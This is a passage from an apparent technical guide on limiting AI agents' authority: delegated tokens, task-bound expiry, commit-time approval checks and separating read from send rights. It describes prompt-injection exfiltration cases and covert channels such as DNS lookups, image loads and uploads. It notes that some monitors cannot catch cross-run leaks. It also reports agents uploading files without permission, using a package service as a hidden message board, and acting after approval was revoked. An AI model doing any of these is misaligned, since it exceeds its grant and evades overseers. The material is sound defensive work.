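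The experiment also did not score final answers. After a refusal, the model got one more decision, which counted as a safe continuation if it was a permitted action that succeeded or no action at all. An agent that gave up would therefore count as safe. The share of safe continuations ranged from 54% for Mistral with the scoped JWT to 100% for Qwen3. DPoP and Open Policy Agent had no measurable benefit over the plain scoped token. This is unsurprising for DPoP, because the main scenarios tested misuse by the token's legitimate holder, not theft.

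### Passing less authority to a sub-agent

Suppose the office assistant starts a sub-agent to read each quote. The simplest method is for the assistant to share its own token, but then the sub-agent can also email the finance manager. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) compares two ways to pass on less authority. With OAuth token exchange, the assistant asks the authorisation server for a narrower token at every handover. With macaroons, a type of token that any holder can restrict further, the assistant makes the narrower token without contacting the server.

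The chain for one quote could have three steps:

| Holder | Restriction added | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Office assistant | The supplier-comparison grant | Search, read three messages and send one email |
| 2. Quote reader | Read only, message 2,117 only | Read one supplier's message |
| 3. Table extractor | First attachment only | Read one attachment |

A macaroon contains the list of restrictions and one signature. Each signature comes from an HMAC, a function that combines a key and a text into a short code and that nobody can feasibly run backwards:

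s₁ = HMAC(server's secret, restriction 1)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, restriction 2)

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, restriction 3)

The quote reader has s₂, so it can add a restriction and compute s₃. The table extractor has only s₃ and cannot compute s₂ from it, so it cannot remove the restriction to one attachment. When the extractor requests the attachment, the server recomputes the codes from its secret, compares the last one with s₃, and checks the request against all three restrictions.

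Veski and colleagues report that narrowing a macaroon is about 30 times faster than a token exchange and that their system makes roughly half as many network calls. The saving comes at the handovers, but the mail service still has to contact the authorisation server to verify the token, because only that server has the secret. The design also assumes that the agents' software passes tokens along correctly, even if their models misbehave.

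*AgentCap* (2026) has each agent sign what it passes on, and treats any attempt to widen authority as a malformed request. Verification works back from the last token to the first. At every handover, it checks the signature, whether the new token is narrower than the old one and whether anyone has revoked it, without relying on earlier results. A system can also limit the length of the chain. In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), an agent with a depth of 0 cannot pass authority on, and a depth of 1 allows a single handover. With a depth of 1, the assistant could start the quote reader, but the quote reader could not start the table extractor.

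Limits on quantity need separate treatment. If the assistant may read three messages and gives each of three sub-agents a token to read three, they could read nine in total. Muruaga's system subtracts what a parent agent has already used from its sub-agents' limit, and software outside the agents keeps the count. If the assistant has opened two messages, a sub-agent starts with one left. Sub-agents that run at the same time must share a counter, and the system must update it before each action, or two of them could both use the last unit.

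Narrower tokens limit what a sub-agent can do but not what its parent can tell it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) makes the same point about ceilings on sub-agents, which restrict only what they can obtain from the policy service. For example, the assistant could paste all three quotes into the table extractor's prompt. The extractor could also include a supplier's hidden instruction in the results it sends back to the assistant, which has permission to send email.

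### Limits on totals

A check that considers one action at a time can approve every step of a forbidden result. The simplest case is repetition, such as the duplicate payment mentioned earlier, and single-use tokens don't prevent it. In an example from *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026), a bank makes a confirmed $500 transfer but its acknowledgement is lost, so the agent retries with a new token and the bank pays twice. The proposed remedy, CapLease, ties the budget to the original confirmation and records it outside the tokens. The supplier grant's one-email limit needs such a record at the gateway.

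Combinations of different actions are harder to control than repetitions of one action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. An instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and nothing in the request itself reveals the problem.

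The monitor tracks each file's lineage, meaning the sources it came from. A new file inherits the sources of everything that went into it, so the lineage of report.csv includes the raw rows. Before the agent sends a file, the monitor compares the file's sources with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps (86.2%), compared with 16 (20.0%) without its record of the accumulated state.

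When Hossain and colleagues used the monitor to block actions by a small Llama model, unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, and the number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. These results depend on a complete record of what the tools did. When part of the record was missing, the monitor caught only 63.8% of the violations that depended on earlier steps.

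Muruaga's system bans combinations of actions within a session, such as reading a confidential document and then sending a message outside the company. To simulate an attacker who fully controlled the model, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run. The system reduced the success rate of attacks that sent data out from between 75% and 100%, depending on the type of task, to 0%. However, the list of banned combinations has to be complete. On a second benchmark, removing one banned pair raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%.

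These bans also block legitimate work. Across 949 combinations of a user's task and an attack, the agent's completion rate for user tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points under strict enforcement, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions. The supplier comparison would go through because the finance manager works for the company. If the recipient were an outside accountant, the employee's request would have to override the ban, and the other checks would have to catch any misuse. An attacker can also avoid the bans by splitting the work between two sessions, because the system keeps a separate history for each.

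In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested an agent, running on Qwen3-30B, that shared calendar information under a consent that capped the total it could reveal. The agent exceeded the cap in 22 of 60 runs with no guard, and still did so in 20 of 60 with a guard that compared each action with the stated purpose. A guard that added up the disclosures reduced this to zero and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. Gemma-4 never exceeded the cap, even without a guard, so the risk also depends on the model.

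Surapani and colleagues nevertheless say that limiting cumulative use of information is the least satisfied of their seven requirements for agent authorisation. They reviewed ten families of mechanisms in 89 sources, covering work up to mid-2026. None of the families computed or enforced a limit on everything an agent learns and reveals, measured against the user's task. Two families, information-flow control and provenance records, got partial credit because they track where data came from.

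The gap persists because permissions apply to individual operations, but the harm may come from what somebody can infer from their combined results. An assistant with access to a calendar, locations, email and contacts can work out relationships that no single source discloses. Tracking can show that all four sources contributed to a message, but not what the message reveals. Researchers developed query audits and added noise to address a similar problem in databases, but Surapani and colleagues argue that these methods don't carry over to an agent that combines text from many tools.

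The systems of Muruaga, Pandey and Hossain narrow this gap, but only for limits that somebody can write down in advance, such as a maximum amount, a forbidden pair or a list of allowed sources. Pandey and colleagues also prove that no monitor that examines a single run can detect one kind of leak. Suppose a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. It offers one slot when a busy hour is an ordinary meeting and a different slot when the same hour is a confidential interview. Both slots are free, so each run complies with the rules, and the leak appears only when someone compares the runs. A monitor that examines single runs and never raises a false alarm will therefore miss every leak of this kind.

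Pandey and colleagues suggest accepting some false alarms, comparing runs, or giving the agent only the information its purpose allows it to use. The third option is the most practical for the office assistant, because messages it never opens cannot influence the comparison.

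## Making authority end when the task ends

The grant for the supplier comparison ends after 30 minutes or when the comparison is sent, whichever comes first. The time limit is easy to enforce because any service can compare a timestamp with a clock. It is harder to end the grant when the comparison is sent, because the mail service has no record of the task and can't detect that it has finished.

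### Four lifetimes

People often mix up four periods when they discuss when an agent's access "expires". The token lifetime is how long a service accepts the credential. The task lifetime runs from the request until the work meets its completion condition or someone abandons it. The approval lifetime is how long the person's consent holds, and the session lifetime is how long the conversation with the agent stays open.

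Suppose the employee asks for the comparison at 9:00 and the harness gets an ordinary one-hour token:

| Time | Event | What ends |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The employee makes the request and the harness gets a 60-minute token | |
| 9:12 | The assistant sends the comparison | The task |
| 9:40 | The employee closes the chat window | The session |
| 10:00 | The mail service stops accepting the token | The token |
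| Months later | The employee removes the assistant's access to the mailbox | The approval |

The token stays valid for 48 minutes after the 12-minute task ends. In that time, a confused agent, a forgotten sub-agent or a thief could use it to read the mailbox and send mail. The mail service will still accept the token after the user closes the chat window. MCP servers can't rely on the end of a session to cut off access either, because the protocol's July 2026 revision removed sessions, according to Descope, a company that sells login software.

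The 10:00 expiry may not end access either, because the harness can exchange a refresh token for another hour of access. OAuth 2.0 has no rule on when refresh tokens expire. Watson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, a draft from the group that maintains OAuth, proposes that the authorisation server report to the application how long it may hold a refresh token without using it and how long the user's authorisation lasts. In Watson's example, these limits are 7 days and 10 days. An application that refreshes on day 7 has 3 days left on both, because a refresh token may not outlast the authorisation behind it. Watson explains that if it could, and the server had to check both dates, bugs could give an application data after the user's permission had ended.

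That would be a real improvement, but neither limit depends on the task. With a 10-day authorisation, the assistant would keep its access for more than nine days after sending the comparison.

### Five ways to end access

The usual methods leave different amounts of authority behind at 9:12:

| Method | What remains at 9:12 | Cost when work runs long |
|---|---|---|
| 5-minute tokens with refresh | 3 minutes, if nothing renews the token | A failed renewal interrupts the work |
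| One 15-minute token without refresh | 3 minutes | Work stops at 9:15 until someone authorises it again |
| Use count of one email | No emails, but any unused searches and reads | A correction needs new permission |
| Limit of 10 turns | 48 minutes on the token | The agent may stop halfway through a set of changes |
| Revocation at completion | Nothing, once every service has applied it | None, but access stays open if the task never completes |

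Short expiry is the simplest method to operate. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft from authors at OpenAI, AWS, Okta and other companies, describes short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. Expiry ends an agent's access only if renewal stops when the task ends. A harness that automatically renews a five-minute token all day has the same access as one with an all-day token, though a stolen five-minute token is usable for less time.

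Access tokens issued without a refresh token expire on their own. Arcade, a company that connects agents to tools, gives 15 minutes as an example lifetime, which would be enough here. But if the third quote arrives at 9:20, the assistant can't open it until the employee authorises the assistant again. Watson notes that such interruptions are worst for users of applications that run in the background, such as a travel planner that relies on their inbox. The draft suggests warning users before access ends, or providing a page where they can extend it.

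To spare the user repeated consent screens, Jia and Peng (2026) propose in *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* that an agent collect the scopes for a whole workflow and ask for them once. But the assistant would then have permission to send mail while it was still searching for the quotes. An overnight job may need that convenience, but a 12-minute one doesn't.

A limit on the number of uses works well for actions that should happen a fixed number of times. Permission to send one email ends when the agent sends it, regardless of how much time has passed. This kind of limit works less well for searches, because nobody can say in advance exactly how many the agent will need. If the agent is allowed five searches and uses two, it can still run three more after the task ends.

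A turn limit caps the number of times the harness runs the model. The supplier comparison takes at least six turns, so a limit of ten leaves some slack and stops a runaway loop early. The limit doesn't affect the token, so a script the agent has already started can carry on. Turns are also a poor measure of time, since a single turn can start a job that runs for hours.

Revoking access at completion is the only method tied to the actual end of the task. It needs a component that can detect completion and reach every service involved. Kasselman and colleagues suggest that services subscribe to a feed of security events. A service that receives notice of a revocation should then end its local sessions and discard cached tokens. If the completion signal never arrives, access stays open, so revocation needs an expiry date as a backup.

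For most office tasks, a combination of limits works best. The agent is allowed to send only one email, and it uses short-lived tokens that the harness can renew only while the task is open. Its access is revoked when the task is complete or when a fixed deadline passes, whichever comes first.

### A worked case: OpenFGA

OpenFGA, an open-source authorisation system, has a guide to task-based authorisation that combines several of these methods. OpenFGA stores permissions as tuples, short records that each name a user, a relation and an object, and the "user" can be a task. In the guide, agents start with no permissions and receive only those each task requires.

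If the tool gateway used OpenFGA for the supplier comparison, the process would be as follows:

1. The gateway creates a task and links it to the office assistant.
2. It writes tuples that let the task search the mailbox, read the quotes the search finds and send mail to the finance manager's address.
3. It attaches conditions to them: an expiry 30 minutes after the grant, and a maximum of one call to the send tool.
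4. At each call, it asks OpenFGA whether this task may use this tool on this object. The question includes the current time, the number of calls so far and the identity of the calling agent. If a different agent tries to use the task, OpenFGA answers no.
5. When the comparison has gone out, the gateway deletes all of the task's tuples.

After step 5, every check for that task fails. The mail token is still valid until 10:00, but the assistant can't use it if only the gateway holds it. The gateway also has to keep an accurate count of calls, since OpenFGA compares the limit with whatever number the gateway supplies.

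Deleting a finished task's tuples doesn't remove approvals that cover more than one task. When a user chooses "allow this for this session", the application writes a tuple that covers every task in the session. "Always allow this" covers every task that agent ever runs. Later tasks inherit these permissions, so choosing "always allow" for the send tool effectively recreates the standing credential.

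A sub-agent that shares its parent's task loses access when the gateway deletes that task's tuples. OpenFGA's guide also allows a sub-agent to have its own, narrower task. This is safer while the sub-agent runs, but the gateway must then delete the second task's tuples as well.

This design handles long tasks fairly easily. If the third quote is late, the gateway can write a new tuple with a later expiry without sending the employee through another OAuth consent screen. Someone still has to decide whether the extension is justified, or the 30-minute limit will renew automatically.

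### What the protocols specify

A developer might expect the common agent protocols to settle how long a permission lasts. So far they mostly leave the question open.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol through which one agent gives work to another, reached version 1.0 in March 2026. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, an article from an open-source project for agent infrastructure, explains that an A2A agent can now pause during a task to request authorisation. The request can pass up a chain of agents until it reaches a person. The protocol does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it.

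A2A's working draft does bar an agent from assuming that a credential obtained during such a pause covers later messages in the same task, unless the implementation, the credential's issuer or a protocol extension allows it. Suppose a sub-agent pauses to ask whether it may open a fourth message. The developer has to decide whether approval covers only that message, the rest of the task or the rest of the year.

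AGNTCY distinguishes standing authority, which belongs to an agent, from task-bound authority, which ends with the task. Its software enforces only standing authority, but it checks the policy at every call, so an administrator's change can take effect on the next call rather than at the next token renewal. AGNTCY also outlines a token that would contain the task's identifier, the permitted action and an expiry time, but its identity service doesn't issue such tokens.

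Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the specification dated 28 July, makes authorisation optional and lets the authorisation server decide whether to issue refresh tokens. If a request fails because a token lacks a scope, the client should ask for a new token that covers the missing scope and all the scopes it requested before. An assistant that first needed to read mail and later needed to send it would end up with a token for both. This keeps the client from losing permissions that other operations need, but access tends to grow during long work as a result.

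The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the Model Context Protocol, presents these provisions as support for long-running tasks that need more privileges as they proceed. That aim is reasonable, but the rules for access tokens and refresh tokens don't tie either to the end of a task. A developer building a harness for 12-minute tasks can at least leave out `offline_access`, the scope clients use to request refresh tokens. According to the protocol's explanation, this scope expresses the client's wish for lasting access and isn't something the resource needs.

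The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has only started work on the problem. The OAuth group's charter, IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), was approved in June and includes authorisation for automated agents in the group's planned work. According to IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), one participant had counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months. Another complained that there were many solutions but no agreement on the problem. Kasselman, who attended the meeting, distinguished quick fixes to existing systems from infrastructure changes that could take nearly a decade.

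*Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026), one of the more complete proposals, adds a record called a Mission, which contains the task a person approved, the permissions derived from it and an expiry date. A Mission is active, revoked or expired. The authorisation server may issue or renew a token only while the Mission is active, and no token it issues may expire later than the Mission. The user can revoke the Mission without having any of its tokens.

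The server can also limit how many times it issues tokens. With five-minute tokens, a limit of three would cover the supplier comparison, which needs an initial token and two renewals. The assistant would lose access at 9:15 even if nobody revoked it.

The proposal has two gaps. First, tokens already issued stay valid until they expire, unless the service checks the Mission's state with the authorisation server at each request. Second, the basic version has no "completed" state, which McGuinness leaves to an optional companion document. In one of the draft's examples, an agent receives a Mission on 15 October to reconcile a quarter's invoices, with an expiry date of 31 December. If the agent finishes the next day, the Mission stays active for another 76 days unless someone revokes it. The draft is an individual proposal, not a standard, and developers who adopt it will still have to make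 the permission end when the work is finished.

### Checking again at the moment of effect

A permission can also end while an action is under way. Suppose the employee approves the comparison email at 9:08. At 9:10 they learn that one supplier has withdrawn its offer, so they cancel the approval. The harness, which read the approval at 9:08, still sends the email at 9:12. The recipient, the text and the token haven't changed, so checks on them still pass.

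Checking the approval again just before sending shortens the time in which a withdrawal can be missed, but doesn't eliminate it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested this with one service that held approvals and another that held support tickets. A second check by the agent's software caught approvals that the owner had already withdrawn. When the owner withdrew approval between that check and the change to the ticket, the unauthorised change went through in all 15 runs.

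Santos-Grueiro's answer is commit-time authorisation, which makes the check part of the change itself:

1. The agent proposes an exact effect, including the operation, the target and a fingerprint of the content. It can identify the approvals it is relying on but can't create or alter the evidence for them.
2. Trusted software collects signed statements from the services that own the relevant facts.
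3. A monitor called CommitGate verifies the statements and looks for one complete justification.
4. The service that makes the change repeats the check and applies the change in a single indivisible operation, so no revocation can come between the two.
5. If another service holds the approval, that service issues a reservation for this exact effect, which works once and expires quickly. The service making the change uses up the reservation as it writes.

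A complete justification can require five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What must be true | For the comparison email |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers this exact effect | The employee has approved this email and not withdrawn the approval |
| Premise | The facts behind the approval still hold | The suppliers' offers haven't changed |
| Dependency | Earlier steps are complete | Every sub-agent has returned its prices |
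| Binding | The request matches what the person approved | The recipient and text are the same |
| Eligibility | This route to the action is still open | Nobody has cancelled the task or this branch of it |

The grant and the binding are always mandatory, while the service's policy determines which of the others apply. All the evidence must belong to the same justification. If C is the set of justifications attached to a request, the service may act only if

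∃J ∈ C: Live(J) ∧ Current(J) ∧ Ready(J) ∧ Bound(J) ∧ Eligible(J)

where the five conditions follow the order of the table and every statement in J must name J. A system that checked each condition separately could combine evidence from two approvals. In Santos-Grueiro's example, approval 3 covers a change to version 7 of a ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and the owner gives approval 4 for the new version but later revokes it. Approval 3 is still live, and approval 4 provides a current version number. A system that pooled them would change version 8, although no live approval covers it.

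Santos-Grueiro examined 17 published security advisories about the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the approval had never covered what the product did. One product, for instance, showed the user a command but hid some of its arguments. The other five were failures of timing, in which the approval still applied after the facts had changed, such as when someone rewrote a script after the user had approved running it. The advisories show that these faults occur in deployed products, but 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so they can't be used to estimate how often.

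The clearest experiment used OpenHands, a toolkit for coding agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each fixed each of two old software bugs twice, then tried to publish the result. The approval for production was revoked without notice after the agent had read it. When the publishing service checked only that the code repository was unchanged, it applied all 12 revoked production writes. The code passed its tests every time. When the service also checked the approval at the moment of publication, it applied none of the 12. In separate runs where the approval still held, the service with both checks applied all 12 writes.

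Those results follow from the design, since a service that doesn't check approvals can't detect a missing one. The agents' behaviour after a refusal is more informative. In 11 of the 12 protected runs, they published to a staging area for which they had separate approval, as instructed. In the remaining run, the agent stopped. A late refusal therefore need not waste the work if somebody has set up a permitted alternative.

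Telling the agent when its approval or the conditions behind it have changed also helps. In another experiment, the prompt stated that the agent could make a change only while both still held. Without notice that they had changed, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task through an unauthorised action in 25 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did so in 30. With a timely notice, the counts fell to 1 for GPT and 0 for Sonnet. A tool for looking up the current status reduced GPT's count to 2 but Sonnet's only to 22, because Sonnet seldom used it. A notice can't help if approval is revoked after the agent last checks.

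CommitGate added only 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first check and, on average, less than 1 millisecond to a complete path of 47 to 57 milliseconds. The comparison system used the same reservations and final check, so these figures measure only the time added by selecting the evidence. They don't include the time that commit-time checks would add to a system that has none.

Contention can waste much more work. When 16 workers tried to change the same record, only one succeeded each time, because its write created a new version and invalidated the other 15 approvals. Reservations also have to last long enough for the software to use them. With 16 workers sharing one busy program, almost none finished within 100 milliseconds, while nearly all did within one second if they were changing different records. A longer reservation loses less work, but it can remain usable after the owner has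 revoked the original approval. For one email a day, a reservation of a few seconds would be fine.

The method protects only changes made through the checking service, and it checks only the facts listed in its policy. A standard mailbox doesn't check the employee's approval when it sends an email, so the gateway has to make the final check just before releasing it. For the supplier comparison, that check should include whether the task is still open. A second email at 9:13 would then be blocked even though the token had 47 minutes left.

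### The close-down list

Ending a task also means removing what the agent leaves behind, some of which keeps working without a token. The gateway or harness should run the close-down automatically, whether the task succeeded, failed or ran out of time. It should first mark the grant as closed, so that no component can issue new tokens for it, and then go through these items in order:

1. Access tokens. Revoke them where the service supports it and delete cached copies. If the service will accept a token until it expires, the gateway should refuse any further request for the task.
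2. Refresh tokens. Revoke any that belong only to this task. One refresh token often serves many tasks, and revoking it would break the others. In that case, the gateway should keep it out of the agent's reach and give each task a short-lived token of its own.
3. Browser sessions. Log out of each website and delete the cookies. Closing the window may leave a login that still works.
4. Scheduled jobs. Cancel tomorrow's nine o'clock check for a late quote, along with any automatic retries. This comes before stopping the sub-agents because a scheduler could start them again.
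5. Sub-agents. Stop each one, delete its separate grants and clear any messages it has queued.
6. Forwarding rules. The mail service applies these by itself, so a rule that copies messages to an outside address will survive every earlier step. Compare the current rules with those that existed before the task, and remove any that the agent added.
7. Shared links. A link to a spreadsheet of the quotes may work for anyone who has it. Disable the links the task created, unless the finance manager still needs one, and give that one an expiry date.
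8. Saved credentials. Look for passwords and keys in the agent's memory, configuration files and working folders. Deleting a copy is not enough if the agent could have put it elsewhere, so replace the credential at the service that issued it. Kasselman and colleagues advise against fixed keys for agents partly because they are hard to replace.

If one step fails, the gateway should continue with the rest and report the failure to a named person. Otherwise, a temporary website outage at step 3 could leave a forwarding rule running overnight.

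## Separating the right to read from the right to send

Revoking the office assistant's access at 9:12 cannot undo a leak at 9:05. While it works on the supplier comparison, the assistant needs a read right (permission to take in information) and a send right (permission to pass information to anyone or anything else). If it holds both without further limits, any message it opens can influence what it sends and to whom.

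### Three capabilities that add up to a leak

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) lists three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. If an agent has all three, an attacker can use prompt injection to make it fetch the private data and send it out. Access to a mailbox gives an agent the first two, because the messages are private and anyone can send one.

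A single product can give an agent untrusted input, private data and a way to send that data out. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and publish changes that exposed the contents of those repositories. Willison lists more than a dozen products with leaks of this type, including Microsoft Copilot, Slack and ChatGPT. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel that let data out. People who combine tools from several vendors can't count on such a fix, because no vendor controls the combination.

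*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) expresses the condition for a leak as a conjunction:

S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

S is access to a secret, T is the event that triggers the harmful behaviour, A is authority to act, E is an allowed path out, and R is someone able to receive the result. Removing any one of these prevents the leak. The paper concerns models with malicious behaviour hidden inside them, but the condition also fits a planted email, which acts as the trigger. The office assistant has to read the quotes, and suppliers have to be able to write to the company, so the developer can't remove S or T. The developer can still limit A and E, which are what the assistant may send and where it may send it.

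Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it changes state or communicates externally

An agent that needs all three properties should not run unsupervised. Property C is broader than Willison's third capability because it also includes actions that send nothing, such as deleting a file.

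Meta applies the rule to an email assistant much like this one and offers three fixes. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without private data, or send mail only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. The first fix won't work for the supplier comparison, because the quotes come from outside companies. The second would only partly work, because the assistant can do without the other 3,997 messages but needs the quotes, which are confidential, at least from rival suppliers. The third fix is the best starting point.

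Meta also lets an agent change its configuration during a session, as long as the change goes only one way. An agent could browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Switching by starting a new session is safe only if nothing carries over from the old one. Agent memory can collect facts from many earlier conversations, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that this can make them all available to one compromised run.

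### How mail services divide reading, drafting and sending

Mail services already separate some of these rights, but they don't all divide them the same way. The table compares Google's scopes for Gmail with Microsoft's permissions for Graph, the interface apps use to access Outlook mail.

| What the app can do | Gmail | Microsoft Graph |
|---|---|---|
| See message details such as sender and subject, but not the text | `gmail.metadata` | `Mail.ReadBasic` |
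| Read messages | `gmail.readonly` | `Mail.Read` |
| Write drafts but not send them | None | `Mail.ReadWrite` |
| Write drafts and send them | `gmail.compose` | `Mail.ReadWrite` plus `Mail.Send` |
| Send without reading the mailbox | `gmail.send` | `Mail.Send` |

The `gmail.compose` scope allows an app to send email as well as write drafts, although its name suggests only drafting. Google describes it as "Manage drafts and send emails", and every other Gmail scope that covers drafts also covers sending. A developer who wants a Gmail assistant that only drafts therefore has to enforce that limit in the gateway. A clumsy alternative is `gmail.insert`, which adds messages to the user's own mailbox, where the assistant could leave the comparison for the employee to forward.

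Microsoft's `Mail.ReadWrite` permission lets an app create, read, update and delete mail, but not send it. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP*, the documentation for a server that connects agents to Outlook, describes a draft-only design built on this permission. The server doesn't request `Mail.Send`, so it can create a draft, but the user has to send it from Outlook. `Mail.ReadWrite` would also let the app delete all 4,000 messages, so the gateway should offer the agent only the call that creates a draft. An assistant that compares quotes doesn't need Microsoft's `Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite` permission, which lets an app change the contents of messages that are no longer drafts but also excludes sending.

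Like Gmail's scopes, Microsoft's permissions can't specify a recipient. But administrators can limit an app that runs without a signed-in user to particular mailboxes. A company could ask suppliers to send quotes to a dedicated address and give the assistant access only to that mailbox, so the assistant couldn't access the employee's other mail.

Permission to change mailbox settings is risky too. Gmail's `gmail.settings.basic` covers filters, and Microsoft notes that `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` does not include permission to send mail. But a rule that forwards incoming mail has the same effect as sending it.

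### Reading that also sends

An agent without permission to send mail can still send data in other ways. Loading a web page sends a request containing the page's address, and that address can contain data. Willison notes that a tool can pass stolen information to an attacker by loading an image, or even by giving the user a link to click. Any contact with an outside server should therefore count as sending, whatever the tool is called.

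| Action | What can leave | Who may receive it | Limit for the office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a web page or load an image | Text in the address | Whoever runs the site | No web access |
| Search the web | The query | The search provider | Search only the mailbox |
| Upload a file to convert or cite it | The whole file | The host, and perhaps the public | Convert files locally |
| Install a software package | Files, if the service accepts them | Other users of the service | A download service that refuses uploads |
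| Save to a shared folder | The file | Everyone with access | A private folder that the harness deletes |

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) describes other ways data can get out. Computers look up a site's name before they connect to it, and these lookups can carry data past many controls that block web requests. In one attack, an agent posted the contents of a private email as a public comment on GitHub. In another, known as EchoLeak, data left Microsoft Copilot through an address that Microsoft had approved, and Microsoft's servers passed it on. A list of approved web domains does not prevent a leak if a service on the list will forward whatever it receives.

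Users rarely see the requests an agent's tools send. Someone who approves a "web search" tool approves every address and query it will use, as *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) points out, and even detailed logs often shorten the addresses. *Silent Egress* (2026) used network traffic to measure leaks and found that agents could send out sensitive information through tool calls without being caught by checks on their written output.

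Sub-agents can also be used to send data out. Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* includes PromptArmor's demonstration of an attack on Google's coding tool Antigravity. Tiny text on a web page led the agent to collect credentials and code, and a browser sub-agent then sent them to a malicious site.

An agent can also send data out when nobody is attacking it. IT-Online reports a case from a set that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. A user asked an unreleased model for the names of large lakes, and it found the right answer. The instructions also called for a source it could cite from the browser, so it uploaded a file to the internet without asking the user and cited that file. A list of lakes is harmless, but an assistant that did this to support a price comparison could publish three confidential quotes. In another case from the set, agents working together exchanged files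 through public hosting sites, even though their task called for local files only.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes training runs in which many agents were supposed to have no internet access and no way to communicate with one another. They could install software from an internal package service, and they found that they could also leave files there. Agents with separate tasks then used the service as a message board to exchange information. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen an agent using the board about a month before a security alert on 27 June. Even after the alert, staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

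A service that agents use only for downloads should refuse uploads, and agents on separate tasks shouldn't share any space where one can write and another can read.

### Fixed recipients and draft-only output

The easiest protection to add is a recipient allowlist, a short list of destinations that the gateway permits. The supplier grant already contains one, with the finance manager's address as its only entry. An allowlist also made Noyan's permission classifier more accurate.

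An allowlist doesn't limit what the email contains. If the assistant can read the whole mailbox, a planted instruction could make it send the employee's medical correspondence to the finance manager. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) similarly notes that if a system restricts only network access and permits email, an attacker can put sensitive data in a plausible message. Each address on the list also needs checking, because one that belongs to a mailing list or forwards to an outside accountant reaches people the developer may not have considered.

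Draft-only output lets a person check the contents as well as the recipient. It suits requests where nobody can list the recipients in advance, such as "reply to whoever asked about the invoice". But it works only if the employee reads the draft, and Meta warns that users may confirm without looking. For a comparison that goes to the same person every week, a fixed recipient is more reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone checking the draft.

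### Separate agents for reading and sending

Another approach, which Willison proposed in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern, splits the work between two models. A planning model decides which tools to call, and a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text so that the planning model never receives it. The planning model might refer to a supplier's message as `quote_1`, and the harness inserts the actual text when a tool needs it.

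The split fails if the reader can return free text to the planner, because that text can contain a planted instruction. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a related attack on systems with several agents, where an instruction planted in a database spreads from one agent to another.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) limit the reader's output by how much information it can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, a choice from a short list carries slightly more, and free text has no fixed limit. If the planner needs to know whether an email contains a meeting request, the reader can answer yes or no. An attacker could still cause a wrong answer but couldn't use it to give the planner new instructions.

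How developers assign tools to agents affects how much legitimate work the security rules block. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) analysed different arrangements of agents, without running a language model, and found that confining sensitive tool calls to specific agents can reduce the amount of legitimate work blocked. In the supplier comparison, sending the email is the only sensitive call, so one small component can handle it.

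According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the pattern can't handle tasks whose steps come from untrusted data, and an attacker can still manipulate what the reader returns. Planners sometimes get around the first limitation in a dangerous way. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a test in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop that could carry out whatever the reader found in the file, with a branch for each tool. Two attacks succeeded this way because nothing checked the resulting calls.

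### Tracking where data came from

A system with information-flow tracking labels each piece of data with its origin or permitted readers, carries the labels along as the agent works, and checks them against a policy before each tool call.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines tracking with the two-model split. The planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and applies the policy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises the choice of Python, because features such as types that change while the program runs make it hard to prove in advance where information could flow.

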